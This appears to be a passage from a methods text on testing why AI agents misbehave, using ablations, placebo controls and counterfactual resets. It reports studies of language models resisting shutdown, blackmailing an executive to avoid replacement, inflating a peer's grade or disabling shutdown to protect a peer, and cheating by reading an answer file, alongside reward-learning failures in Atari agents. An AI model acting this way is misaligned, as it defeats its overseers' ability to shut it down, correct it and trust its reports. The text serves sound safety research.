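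Rates near 0% or 100% can also create an apparent interaction between causes. Suppose that, in the logistic curve used for the goal-randomization test, the starting value in the exponent is −1, the cue adds 2 and the benefit adds 4. The two effects add up in the exponent, but the detour rates are 27% with neither, 73% with the cue alone, 95% with the benefit alone and 99% with both. The interaction is −42 percentage points only because the rate can't go above 100%. Reporting the four rates along with the interaction lets readers check for this.

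### A ladder that paid

The agent that stood on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge shows how a reward function can turn a useful step into an end in itself. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without access to the score in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 agent steps or about 1.7 seconds long. A network then learned to assign a reward to each screen image so that the preferred clip in a pair tended to have the higher total.

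*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains the ladder by how people judge such clips. A person comparing two clips in which the agent collects nothing may prefer the one that ends with the agent close to the key, because success is more likely from there. The learning method treats preferences as reflecting only the reward inside the clip, so it assigns a reward to being near success. This explanation is plausible but may not cover every case. Most of the Atari experiments used a simulated annotator that judged clips by the game's true score and so did not consider what might happen after the clip. In those experiments, the network may have spread the reward for the key over the images just before it, since training constrains only the total reward for each clip.

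A small error in a learned reward function can change which behaviour is optimal. Consider an agent that waits in a common state with a reward of 0 and has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving at each step. It then enters a middle state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal worth 20, which returns it to the common state. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 of every 102 steps waiting, one in the middle state and one at the goal, so it averages (−1 + 20)/102 = 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the middle state 1 instead of −1. Moving on then averages (1 + 20)/102 = 0.21 in learned reward, while staying in the middle state averages 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

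This is likely when the most rewarding state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when they stopped collecting new comparisons. While comparisons continue, the annotator can mark the behaviour down.

An ablation can distinguish an agent that climbs the ladder to get the key from one that climbs because the ladder itself is rewarded. If the key is visible but impossible to collect, an agent retrained under the true score has no reason to climb, while an agent retrained under the learned reward should still climb and stay. Deleting the key from the screen would be a worse test, because the learned reward depends on the image and might change too. Retraining with the reward for the top rung set to 0 would also test whether that reward causes the behaviour.

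*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* applies the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, they will approve of steps towards shutdown, and a learned reward function may reward those steps. Suppose that waiting beside the tile earns 0.2 per step, and stepping onto it earns 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, waiting indefinitely returns 2, so the agent never steps onto the tile. It avoids shutdown because people rewarded it for approaching shutdown, and closing the rooms would not change its behaviour.

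### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a CoinRun agent with a correct reward function, which gave 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They then ran a frozen-policy ablation, putting the coin in random places to remove the benefit of running to the end of the level. The agent still ran past the coin to the end.

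An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin slightly less often than this baseline, so it probably had some influence on them. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake accidental pickups for a much stronger influence.

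The experimenters also trained new agents with the coin placed at random in a share of the levels. Moving it in 2% of them greatly reduced the tendency to run past it, and moving it more often reduced the tendency further. This shows that the algorithm and the game did not make running to the end unavoidable. Such a small change is not always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues also varied the position of a piece of cheese that had always been in the top right corner of a maze. Agents kept relying on the location until the cheese was placed within a quite large region around that corner.

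Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result that helps explain why it matters what share of training levels separate the true goal from a substitute. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If the separating levels make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere can still meet this standard. The result doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

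If the rooms at the fork were closed in 2% of training episodes, agents would have very little reason to notice. An agent that always goes round loses a reward of 1 in each of those episodes, or 0.02 on average, out of a best possible average of 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 1 = 8.84, so training could reach 99.8% of the optimum without teaching it to check the rooms. An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun can lose the entire reward for a level, which may be why so few levels were enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that keep choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best return. These methods made agents more robust than a fixed random mixture did, although some agents still pursued the substitute.

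An agent that ignores the coin could be heading right or heading for the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future return, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so experimenters who want to know what an agent will do should test the policy rather than rely on the critic's estimates.

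Another of their experiments is closer to hoarding. An agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. Training had twice as many chests as keys, while the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although the delay lowered its discounted return. Unlike the agent on the ladder, it had never been rewarded for the behaviour itself. It kept collecting keys because they had all been useful in training. Someone who saw only the hoarding could easily take it for an agent that values resources because they help with its goal.

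### Placebo changes

Closing the rooms also changes how the hub looks, and perhaps how hard the task is to learn and how long episodes last. Any of these changes could alter the detour rate. Bouton reports that habits in rats weaken when the animals are tested in a different box, so a visible change might lower the detour rate by disrupting a habit.

A placebo change alters these other features in the same way but keeps the benefit. Adams and Dickinson used this kind of control when they gave the control rats an aversion to a food the rats had never earned by pressing the lever.

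| What else the ablation changes | How this could mislead | Placebo change at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A trained agent behaves erratically in an unfamiliar scene | Brick up three alcoves that never paid, and leave the rooms open |
| Difficulty | New agents learn little and go either way | Leave the rooms open, but put them at the end of a longer corridor |
| Episode length | Short episodes add fewer steps to the training data | Let a room pay 10 at once and end the episode |

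The experimenter has to recalculate the value margin for each placebo. Three extra corridor steps lower the return from going round from 9 to 9 × 0.729 ≈ 6.6, still well above the tile's 1. A single reward of 10 on entering a room, discounted by one step, gives a return of exactly 9.

Suppose a frozen agent takes the detour 96% of the time normally, 70% with the alcoves bricked up (the placebo) and 20% with the rooms bricked up. The bricks alone account for 26 points of the fall, which leaves 50 for the loss of the benefit. Without the placebo, the experimenter would have attributed all 76 points to the loss of the benefit. The subtraction assumes that bricks over the alcoves disturb the agent as much as bricks over the rooms, which is more likely if both use the same number of bricks at the same distance from the fork. Matching the placebo to the real change is harder in language, where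 rewording a shutdown instruction can change its clarity, emphasis and apparent authority at the same time.

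## Shutdown resistance in language models: a dispute over ablations

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and a team at Google DeepMind ran nearly the same shutdown experiment on language models. Palisade found that several models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. The DeepMind team then changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and the interference disappeared. These changes work as frozen-policy ablations, since nobody retrained the models. The two groups disagree about what the disappearance means.

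### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In Palisade's experiment, a model works through a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model receives a notice that running the command again will shut down its computer, which would prevent it from finishing the list. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it interferes with the shutdown and carries on.

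Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* highlights the rates for the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. These models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the prompt did not ask them to allow it. When the user's message included this request, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the request explicitly covered unfinished tasks, and in 2% when it also took priority over every other instruction.

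The position of the request also mattered. A developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so a model that was merely unsure which instruction took priority should have obeyed the request more often when it was in the system prompt. Schlatter and colleagues found that models consistently obeyed it less often there, and they have no established explanation for this. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

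*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that Grok 4 accounts for most of the shutdown resistance. This claim fits the results better when the request was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, where OpenAI's o4-mini also resisted in 23.4% of trials.

### Five conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Google DeepMind team built its own version of the experiment before Palisade released its code. The model had to submit all its answers together at the end, so a shutdown partway through would prevent it from submitting any. The shutdown notice came with the third problem. The team ran 1,000 episodes in each condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted an episode as compliant only if the model's next action after the notice was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

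| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Notice during the task, no advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with a request to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Under this strict definition, a model also failed to comply if it tried to submit its answers early or save its work, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini interfered with the shutdown 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful interference. The perfect scores are easier to compare, because a model that complies immediately has not interfered under either definition. The team also tested o3 and o4-mini in the last three conditions, with 500 samples per model in each, and both complied every time.

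Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong in the first two conditions. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge, in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to classify the reasoning and checked a sample of its classifications by hand.

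The rise from 33% to 89% is a little misleading, because the warning cut the number of non-compliant episodes from about 930 to 160. Episodes in which Gemini suspected a puzzle fell from roughly 310 to 140, while the others fell from roughly 620 to fewer than 20. The warning seems to have eliminated nearly all the non-compliance except where Gemini thought it was supposed to find a way round the notice.

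### Why Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well

Palisade had also tried to make the priority clear, with less success. To find out why, the Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's prompts in its own environment. They again worked less well than the team's prompts, so the difference lay at least partly in the wording. A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also found that wording mattered. It kept Palisade's code and tested o4-mini 100 times with each set of prompts. The model resisted in about 15% of trials with Palisade's wording and in none with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. The 15% is lower than Palisade's own 23.4%, but with 100 trials, chance could just about account for the gap.

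Google DeepMind's wording made two changes at once. It put shutdown first and told the model to keep requesting the next problem. The team added the second instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped without running any command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Under the strict definition, a model that stops and waits is not complying, even if it stops in order to allow the shutdown. Palisade's prompts asked models to allow the shutdown but did not explain how.

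This probably explains some of the poor results with Palisade's prompts in Google DeepMind's environment. It can't explain Palisade's own results, since a model that merely stopped would not have counted as resisting there. It also means the clearer priority can't explain the whole rise from 84% to 100%. A fairer test would use a 2×2 design, adding each sentence separately and then both together.

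Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's response that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often do not eliminate it, and that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. That is a good reason to worry about the behaviour whatever causes it. The Google DeepMind team largely agrees, but describes the danger as accidents in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

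### No failures in a thousand episodes

A thousand episodes without a failure are compatible with a small failure rate. If a model fails with probability p in each episode, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 episodes, 0.6% for 500, and 3% for the 100 trials in BlueDot's replication. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that received 100,000 shutdown notices would resist about 300 times. It would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The bound also applies only to one trained model and one prompt. The Google DeepMind team makes no wider claim for its instructions, and says resistance might well return in a modified environment.

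The condition in which Gemini learns that it will be wiped has a more serious problem. The team added this threat to instructions that had already brought compliance to 100%, which left very little room to see an effect. Suppose the threat adds 2 to the exponent of the logistic curve used for the goal-randomization test. A model that resisted in 16% of episodes without the threat would then resist in 58% with it. But if clear instructions had already cut the rate to 0.01%, the threat would raise it only to about 0.07%, and almost half of all thousand-episode runs would contain no resistance. The team could therefore easily have missed a fairly strong preference for survival.

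The threat should be tested in the second condition, because Gemini complied 84% of the time there, which left room for resistance to rise. Palisade ran a similar test in 2025. It warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, and resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Palisade was cautious about the result because it thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

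### Unclear priorities or outweighed reasons

The Google DeepMind team thought the model didn't know which of the user's two conflicting instructions to put first. It obeyed when the priority was clear, and also when the shutdown came after the task, which removed the conflict. A member of the team compared the original situation to an escape room with trivially easy problems, where a voice then announces that taking the next key will end the game. A player might reasonably suppose that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

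A critic replied in the public discussion that the model had noticed that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and had acted to prevent this. That is instrumental reasoning, and a clearer instruction may leave that reasoning in place and only give the model a stronger reason to allow the shutdown. Suppose a model gives a weight of 5 to finishing the task, 1 to a vague request to allow shutdown, and 10 to an emphatic one. It will resist after the vague request and comply after the emphatic one, although its reason for resisting is equally strong in both cases. The critic therefore expected that designers could suppress each unwanted behaviour they thought of, but that others would appear in situations their instructions did not cover.

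Changing the instructions can't decide between these readings, because both predict that clear instructions will work. An experimenter has to keep the wording fixed and change how much the behaviour helps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this in their benchmark of official procedures and shortcuts. They compared two versions in which the same rules forbid the shortcut. The official procedure works in the first version but can't succeed in the second, so there the model has to break the rules to complete the task. The rate of shortcuts was 15.7 percentage points higher in the second version, or 33 more cases with 210 trials in each.

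Unclear instructions do not easily explain this rise, since the prohibition was equally clear in both versions. The rise supports the critic's reading, but only some of the shortcuts involve avoiding shutdown, and most of the cases came from two Gemini models. There was also no comparable rise in a version of the benchmark that describes success as critical. If models were simply trading off the task against the rules, higher stakes should have made the shortcut more common. Perhaps stakes matter little as long as there is still an honest way to finish.

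### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

In the same discussion, one of the Google DeepMind researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model avoids a shutdown because being shut down would stop it from doing what the user has asked. In the general kind, reinforcement learning as a whole has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, whatever the task, though explicit instructions may still override that tendency. The researcher thought that obedience plus the narrow kind fully explained the results, and that the experiment gave no further evidence for the general kind.

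The table sets out what each account predicts for the rate of resistance.

| Change to the experiment | Unclear priorities | Narrow instrumental convergence | General instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put shutdown clearly first | Stops | Stops if the instruction outweighs the task | Stops if the instruction outweighs survival |
| Ask for shutdown after the task | Stops | Stops | Continues unless the request outweighs survival |
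| Shut down during the task, but submit the answers automatically | Mostly stops | Stops | Continues |
| Keep a clear prohibition, but make resistance the only way to finish | No change | Rises | Little change |
| Tell the model that it will be wiped | No change | No change | Rises |
| Give the model no task | No resistance | No resistance | Continues |

The first row shows why the most striking result, the rise to 100%, is weak evidence about motives. The second row is more useful. All three models complied there every time, which counts against a strong general tendency to resist shutdown. The comparison is not exact, though, because the original experiment used a notice that the next command would cause a shutdown, while the later version directly told the model to shut down. The third row would avoid this difference by keeping the notice in the middle of the task and removing only the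 disadvantage of complying.

The critic disputed that the narrow kind was separate and lesser. Suppose a model receives a new goal in every session and works out each time that a shutdown would get in the way. It will avoid shutdown in nearly every session without any lasting wish to survive. That is very close to Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what many different goals have in common. The name "general" is therefore a little misleading. A tendency to survive that operates without any current goal looks more like a final value, or a habit left over from training. The narrow kind becomes evidence for Bostrom's thesis if it appears across many tasks, and a single experiment with maths problems can't show that it does.

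The distinction still matters for safety because it affects what a designer can do. If a model's goals come from its instructions, the designer can add a constraint in plain language and give it priority over everything else. The researcher thought this was a much easier problem than a model with long-term goals of its own. The critic doubted that a general constraint would be enough and thought designers would have to name each behaviour. In a related exchange, a participant asked whether telling the model that its real goal was to follow the user's intent would stop the resistance. The reply was that it wouldn't, because a model in such a strange situation can't tell what the user intends.

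The general kind also predicts that reinforcement learning will produce the tendency. Alparslan and colleagues found only a temporary rise in instrumentally convergent reasoning across the checkpoints they tested. Between the first checkpoint and the final model, such reasoning disappeared from 13 of the 76 tasks and appeared in 3 others. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But that training used problems with checkable answers, and the critic expected the tendency to grow with training on long tasks, which the study does not cover.

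### A threat without a conflict of goals

In 2025 Anthropic tested something close to the last row of the table. A model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it. The emails also contained compromising information about the executive, which the model could use for blackmail. In most versions the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. In one version Anthropic removed this conflict by assigning no goal and stating in the emails that the replacement had exactly the same priorities but performed better. Most models still blackmailed the executive.

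Neither unclear priorities nor the narrow kind of instrumental convergence straightforwardly predicts this, because the model has no assigned task that the replacement would interrupt. The result is probably the best evidence in this dispute for something more general, but the models' written reasoning makes it less clear. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Those models had supplied their own goal, so the narrow kind could still apply. Others distrusted the assurance about the new system or invented a rule that permitted self-preservation, and a few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including the models' distrust of the setup.

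The scenario also lacks a control in which the model is not threatened. The executive who plans to replace the model is also the subject of compromising emails. This setup suggests blackmail, much as it would in a thriller, and a model might continue the story without any stake in its own survival. A control could keep every email but have the executive replace the company's accounting software instead. If blackmail remained common, the threat to the model could not be the reason.

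In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) applied a comparable swap to models' stated choices. They asked 23 models whether a new system should replace an old one. Each model judged the same facts twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed successor. Across 1,000 scenarios, most models let their role override the merits more than 40% of the time. As the system in use, they cited drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when they were the successor. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model weakened the bias, and describing it as a competitor strengthened it.

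An unfinished task does not explain this pattern, and the facts stay the same, so the assigned role must cause the difference. But the models may have learned how incumbents argue from human writing, and arguing against being replaced is very different from acting to prevent it.

Later work suggests that shutdown resistance depends heavily on both the prompt and the model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind study, from March 2026, of blackmail and similar efforts to avoid shutdown. The study traced this behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and the behaviour almost vanished without such language. In an informal rerun of Anthropic's code on five newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose the harmful action, while Gemini 3 Pro chose it most often. Each model went through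 150 trials of the original version, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful choices is about 2% for the two models that made none. Claude's reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, so its results may not carry over to real use.

### With and without a peer

Potter and colleagues found a different trigger for self-preservation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They placed eight models in scenarios where doing the assigned work honestly would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, the peer. A typical task was to grade the peer's work, and the peer would be shut down if its grade was too low. Nobody asked the models to protect the peer, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating its grade.

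In other trials, where the model itself faced shutdown, Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown 1% of the time without a peer and 31% of the time, on average, when it knew that a peer existed. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, reports larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The unclear-priorities account does not fit these results well. According to Kahn, the prompts did not stress the importance of the task, and disabling the shutdown did not help the model complete it. The second point also rules out the narrow kind, at least for the goal the user assigned. The 1% rate without a peer is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to survive, which should not depend on a peer being present.

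Some of the models' reasoning suggests another possibility. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that if it shut down, its peer would lose a partner. The model may have acquired a goal that nobody assigned, the peer's welfare, and treated its own survival as instrumental to it. But Potter and colleagues also list role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm as possible causes, and Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the team does not know which explanation is right.

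Adding a peer changes the story as well as the model's possible reasons for acting, so the comparison is more like changing a cue than removing a benefit. Experimenters could separate these two effects by keeping the peer in every trial and varying whether it depends on the model. If Gemini protects itself for the peer's sake, it should stop when the peer would do just as well without Gemini. The peer's needs should make little difference if a story about two AI partners is enough to prompt the behaviour.

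### Replications and newer models

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with five of the original models, using 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. It confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but the size of the difference didn't always match. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results from before when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, perhaps because Google had updated the model. Outside researchers can't keep a fixed copy of a closed model, so a frozen-policy ablation on one is hard to repeat.

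The replication's most informative change was to replace the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. A broad reluctance to harm whoever is being judged therefore seems the more likely cause, and loyalty among AI systems seems unlikely. The swap tested only how models treat others, so it is still unclear why a peer makes a model protect itself.

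Two further results do not fit well with the idea that more capable or more heavily trained models will resist more. In the Qwen3.5 family, protection of peers declined as models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, though not at every step. In OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed during training, going from 16.3 after imitation of example answers to 17.5 after preference tuning and 15.1 in the final model. The types of misbehaviour did change, so measuring only one type could have shown a large improvement or deterioration.

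The replication also added a newer model, Kimi K3. When it protected a peer against instructions, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification. The older Kimi K2.5 did so in 99% of such cases. A language model classified the reasoning, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced an action. But if these records are even roughly accurate, the Kimi models understood what the user wanted and did something else, so clearer wording alone would be less likely to stop them than it was to stop Gemini in the maths task.

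## Restarting from altered states: counterfactual resets

Rewriting the instructions can affect everything a model does from the start of an episode. If Gemini then resists shutdown less often, the cause may be how it approached the maths problems before the shutdown notice arrived. A counterfactual reset avoids this uncertainty by making the change at the moment of decision. The experimenter returns a trained agent to a saved state, changes one variable, and compares what follows with an unchanged branch. Both branches have the same past, so any difference must come from the change or from chance.

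### Saving the fork and running two branches

To test the detour, the experimenter follows these steps:

1. Switch off learning and run the trained agent until it reaches the fork.
2. Save the state of the environment, the agent's memory and the position of every random number generator.
3. Restore all of these, change nothing, and let the agent continue.
4. Restore them again, change one variable, and let the agent continue with the same random numbers.
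5. Record whether the agent goes round the tile in each branch.
6. Repeat with forks saved from many other episodes.

The estimated effect of the change is the average difference between the branches:

effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ′ − Yᵢ)

Here n is the number of saved forks. Yᵢ is 1 if the agent goes around the tile in the unchanged branch from fork i and 0 if it steps onto it. Yᵢ′ is defined the same way for the changed branch.

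Suppose an experimenter saves 200 forks. The agent switches from the detour to the tile at 152 of them, switches the other way at 2, and does the same thing in both branches at the remaining 46. The effect is (2 − 152)/200, or −75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points. Saving ten thousand forks would make the estimate more precise for this trained agent, but would give no information about how another training run would turn out.

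### Observing and intervening

Waiting for episodes in which the rooms happen to be empty would be easier, but it could mislead in the same way as watching the agents in the grass-and-sand maze. If the rooms are usually empty when the floor is grey, an agent that follows green floor will seem to be responding to the reward.

The do-operator, which appeared in the calculation for that maze, expresses the difference between waiting for a change and making it. Déletang and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as a set of equations. Each equation gives the next state of the world, or of the agent's memory, as a function of what came before and a random seed. Writing do(rooms empty) means deleting the equation that normally determines what is in the rooms, putting "empty" in its place, and leaving every other equation alone. The floor keeps whatever colour it had. A reset therefore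 estimates

P(detour | do(rooms empty)) − P(detour | do(rooms pay)).

Setting the pill's position independently of the floor was an intervention of this kind, and it showed that agent A was following the floor. A reset that also keeps the random numbers fixed can show what the agent would have done at a fork in a single episode if the rooms had been empty.

### Putting out the lamps

Suppose each room has a lamp that is visible from the fork and lit only while the room gives reward. With the same rewards as in the ablation, the detour's value margin is 8 while room B gives reward and −1 when no room does. In the changed branch, room B stops giving reward and its lamp goes out just as the agent reaches the fork.

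The agent must already have learned what the lamps mean, so the training schedule needs the same precautions as with the bricks. Some episodes should start in the hub with different lamps lit, while those that start at the fork should always have room B's lamp lit.

An agent that goes round for the sake of room B should now switch to the tile. If it has only learned a fixed response, it will go round as before. Most of the mundane explanations also predict no change, so the experimenter needs to run more branches from the same saved forks to tell these explanations apart.

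| Change at the saved fork | Explanation that predicts fewer detours |
|---|---|
| Room B stops paying and its lamp goes out | The agent chooses the detour for the reward in the room |
| Green floor now leads to the tile and grey floor to the hub | The agent follows a misleading cue |
| A visible sign shows that the hub bonus has gone | The agent goes to the hub for the bonus |
| Clearer wording puts stopping at the tile before the work | The agent misread its instructions |

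An agent that has misread its instruction might also make fewer detours when the lamp goes out, if it concludes that there is no work left to do in room B. If the detours come from an accident of exploration, a bias in the algorithm or a habit from pretraining, they should not change in any of these branches. To tell those three explanations apart, the experimenter has to train new agents or test the network from before reinforcement learning.

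### Shared random numbers

Sharing random numbers between the branches helps most when the effect is small. Suppose an agent goes round 96% of the time with the lamp lit and 94% of the time with it out. At each fork it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and goes round if the number is below 0.96 with the lamp lit or below 0.94 with it out. If both branches use the same number, they differ only when it falls between those values, which happens at 2% of forks. With separate numbers they differ at about 9.5% of forks, mostly by chance, and the experimenter needs nearly five times as many forks for the same precision. If putting out the lamp cut the rate from 96% to 20%, sharing would make very little difference.

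A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so a more general method is needed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses Gumbel-Max sampling, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When these numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its original probability. To replay a model's choices under a changed prompt, the researchers keep the random numbers and recompute only the probabilities. The benefit of reusing the random numbers fades once the branches contain different text, because the same numbers then apply to different choices.

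A saved state can easily leave out how far the random number generator has advanced through its sequence, and a run restored from that state may then differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program took the actions, so no language model added randomness. Five copies restored from the same state with the same seed always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference.

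Comparing restored copies with one another would therefore have missed the fault, as would checking the final outcome, which was the same in all 24 states. An experimenter should compare the unchanged branch with the original run, action by action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an exact match may be impossible for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. In that case, the experimenter has to run each branch many times and check that the unchanged branch shows the behaviour about as often as uninterrupted runs do.

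Restarting an agent can also change what it does. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this in a benchmark that tests whether one model can rescue another's failed run by replacing a single action. The benchmark returns to the chosen step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each observation matches the original byte for byte. The original model then continues five times after the replacement and five times after a placebo, in which it repeats its own original action through the same mechanism. If it succeeds three times after the replacement and once after the placebo, the replacement is credited with only the difference, 40 percentage points. Step 3 of the algorithm controls for the same effect at the fork, because both branches are saved and restored in the same way.

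### Early tests on small agents

Two other experiments by Déletang and colleagues are closer to the fork than the grass-and-sand maze is. In one, a cue at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end. The agents could see only one tile around them. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still turned the correct way 99.6% of the time, but the agent without memory did so only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other. It had kept to the wall on the side where it would have to turn, so its position served as its memory. Moving an agent during a reset can therefore erase information the experimenter did not mean to change.

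In the other experiment, an agent appeared to hoard keys. A reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed and could be opened with a key. One agent had trained with the door both open and closed, and a second had trained only with it closed. When the experimenters closed the door, both agents took the key 99.8% of the time. When they opened it, the first agent took the key 51.3% of the time and the second took it 99.6% of the time. The second agent had never had any reason to check the door, so it could take unnecessary keys without valuing them for their own sake or keeping them in case they were useful later. The first agent may have picked up some of its unnecessary keys by walking over them.

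In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Researchers had suggested that trained agents dig tunnels on purpose, clearing one column so that the ball can bounce along the top of the wall and remove many bricks quickly. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) used resets to test this more ambitious claim. In *TOYBOX*, they rebuilt Breakout and two other Atari games so that an experimenter could pause a game, edit its state and resume. They removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long a trained agent took to hit the last one, repeating this for every brick on the board.

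An agent that tunnels on purpose should aim for the remaining brick wherever it is. This agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and some bricks to its left a little more slowly. The other bricks all took longer, and about the same time as each other. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in an earlier paper also called *TOYBOX*, ran the test 30 times per board on two agents. One tended to send the ball to the right and the other to the centre, whatever the board looked like, so the researchers rejected the tunnelling hypothesis for both. Their result does not show whether the agent that prompted the original suggestion tunnelled on purpose, and all these agents were small networks playing one simple game.

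### Branching a language model's transcript

With a language model, the experimenter can cut a transcript at any sentence and have the model continue from there many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's blackmail scenario. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 transcripts that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning. They then compared the model's final responses with and without that sentence.

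Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the transcript. Statements that the model's survival was its top priority usually disappeared after one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means two distributions are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome near an even split, a value of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect.

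This is evidence that the models' statements that survival mattered did not cause the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about whether the threat of replacement mattered, because the emails announcing it were still in the prompt. Testing that would require a branch with different emails. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves.

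Where the experimenter cuts the transcript can also determine the result. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, gave models a number-guessing task in which hints were correct only 70% of the time, but the answer was stored in a file that the models could find. Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the file in 6 of 99 ordinary runs. When it continued from just the first paragraph of one cheating run, it cheated in 25 of 29 attempts. An experimenter who saves a state after the model has effectively committed itself may find that no change to it has any effect. Restarting the same episode from several earlier points would show whether this has happened.

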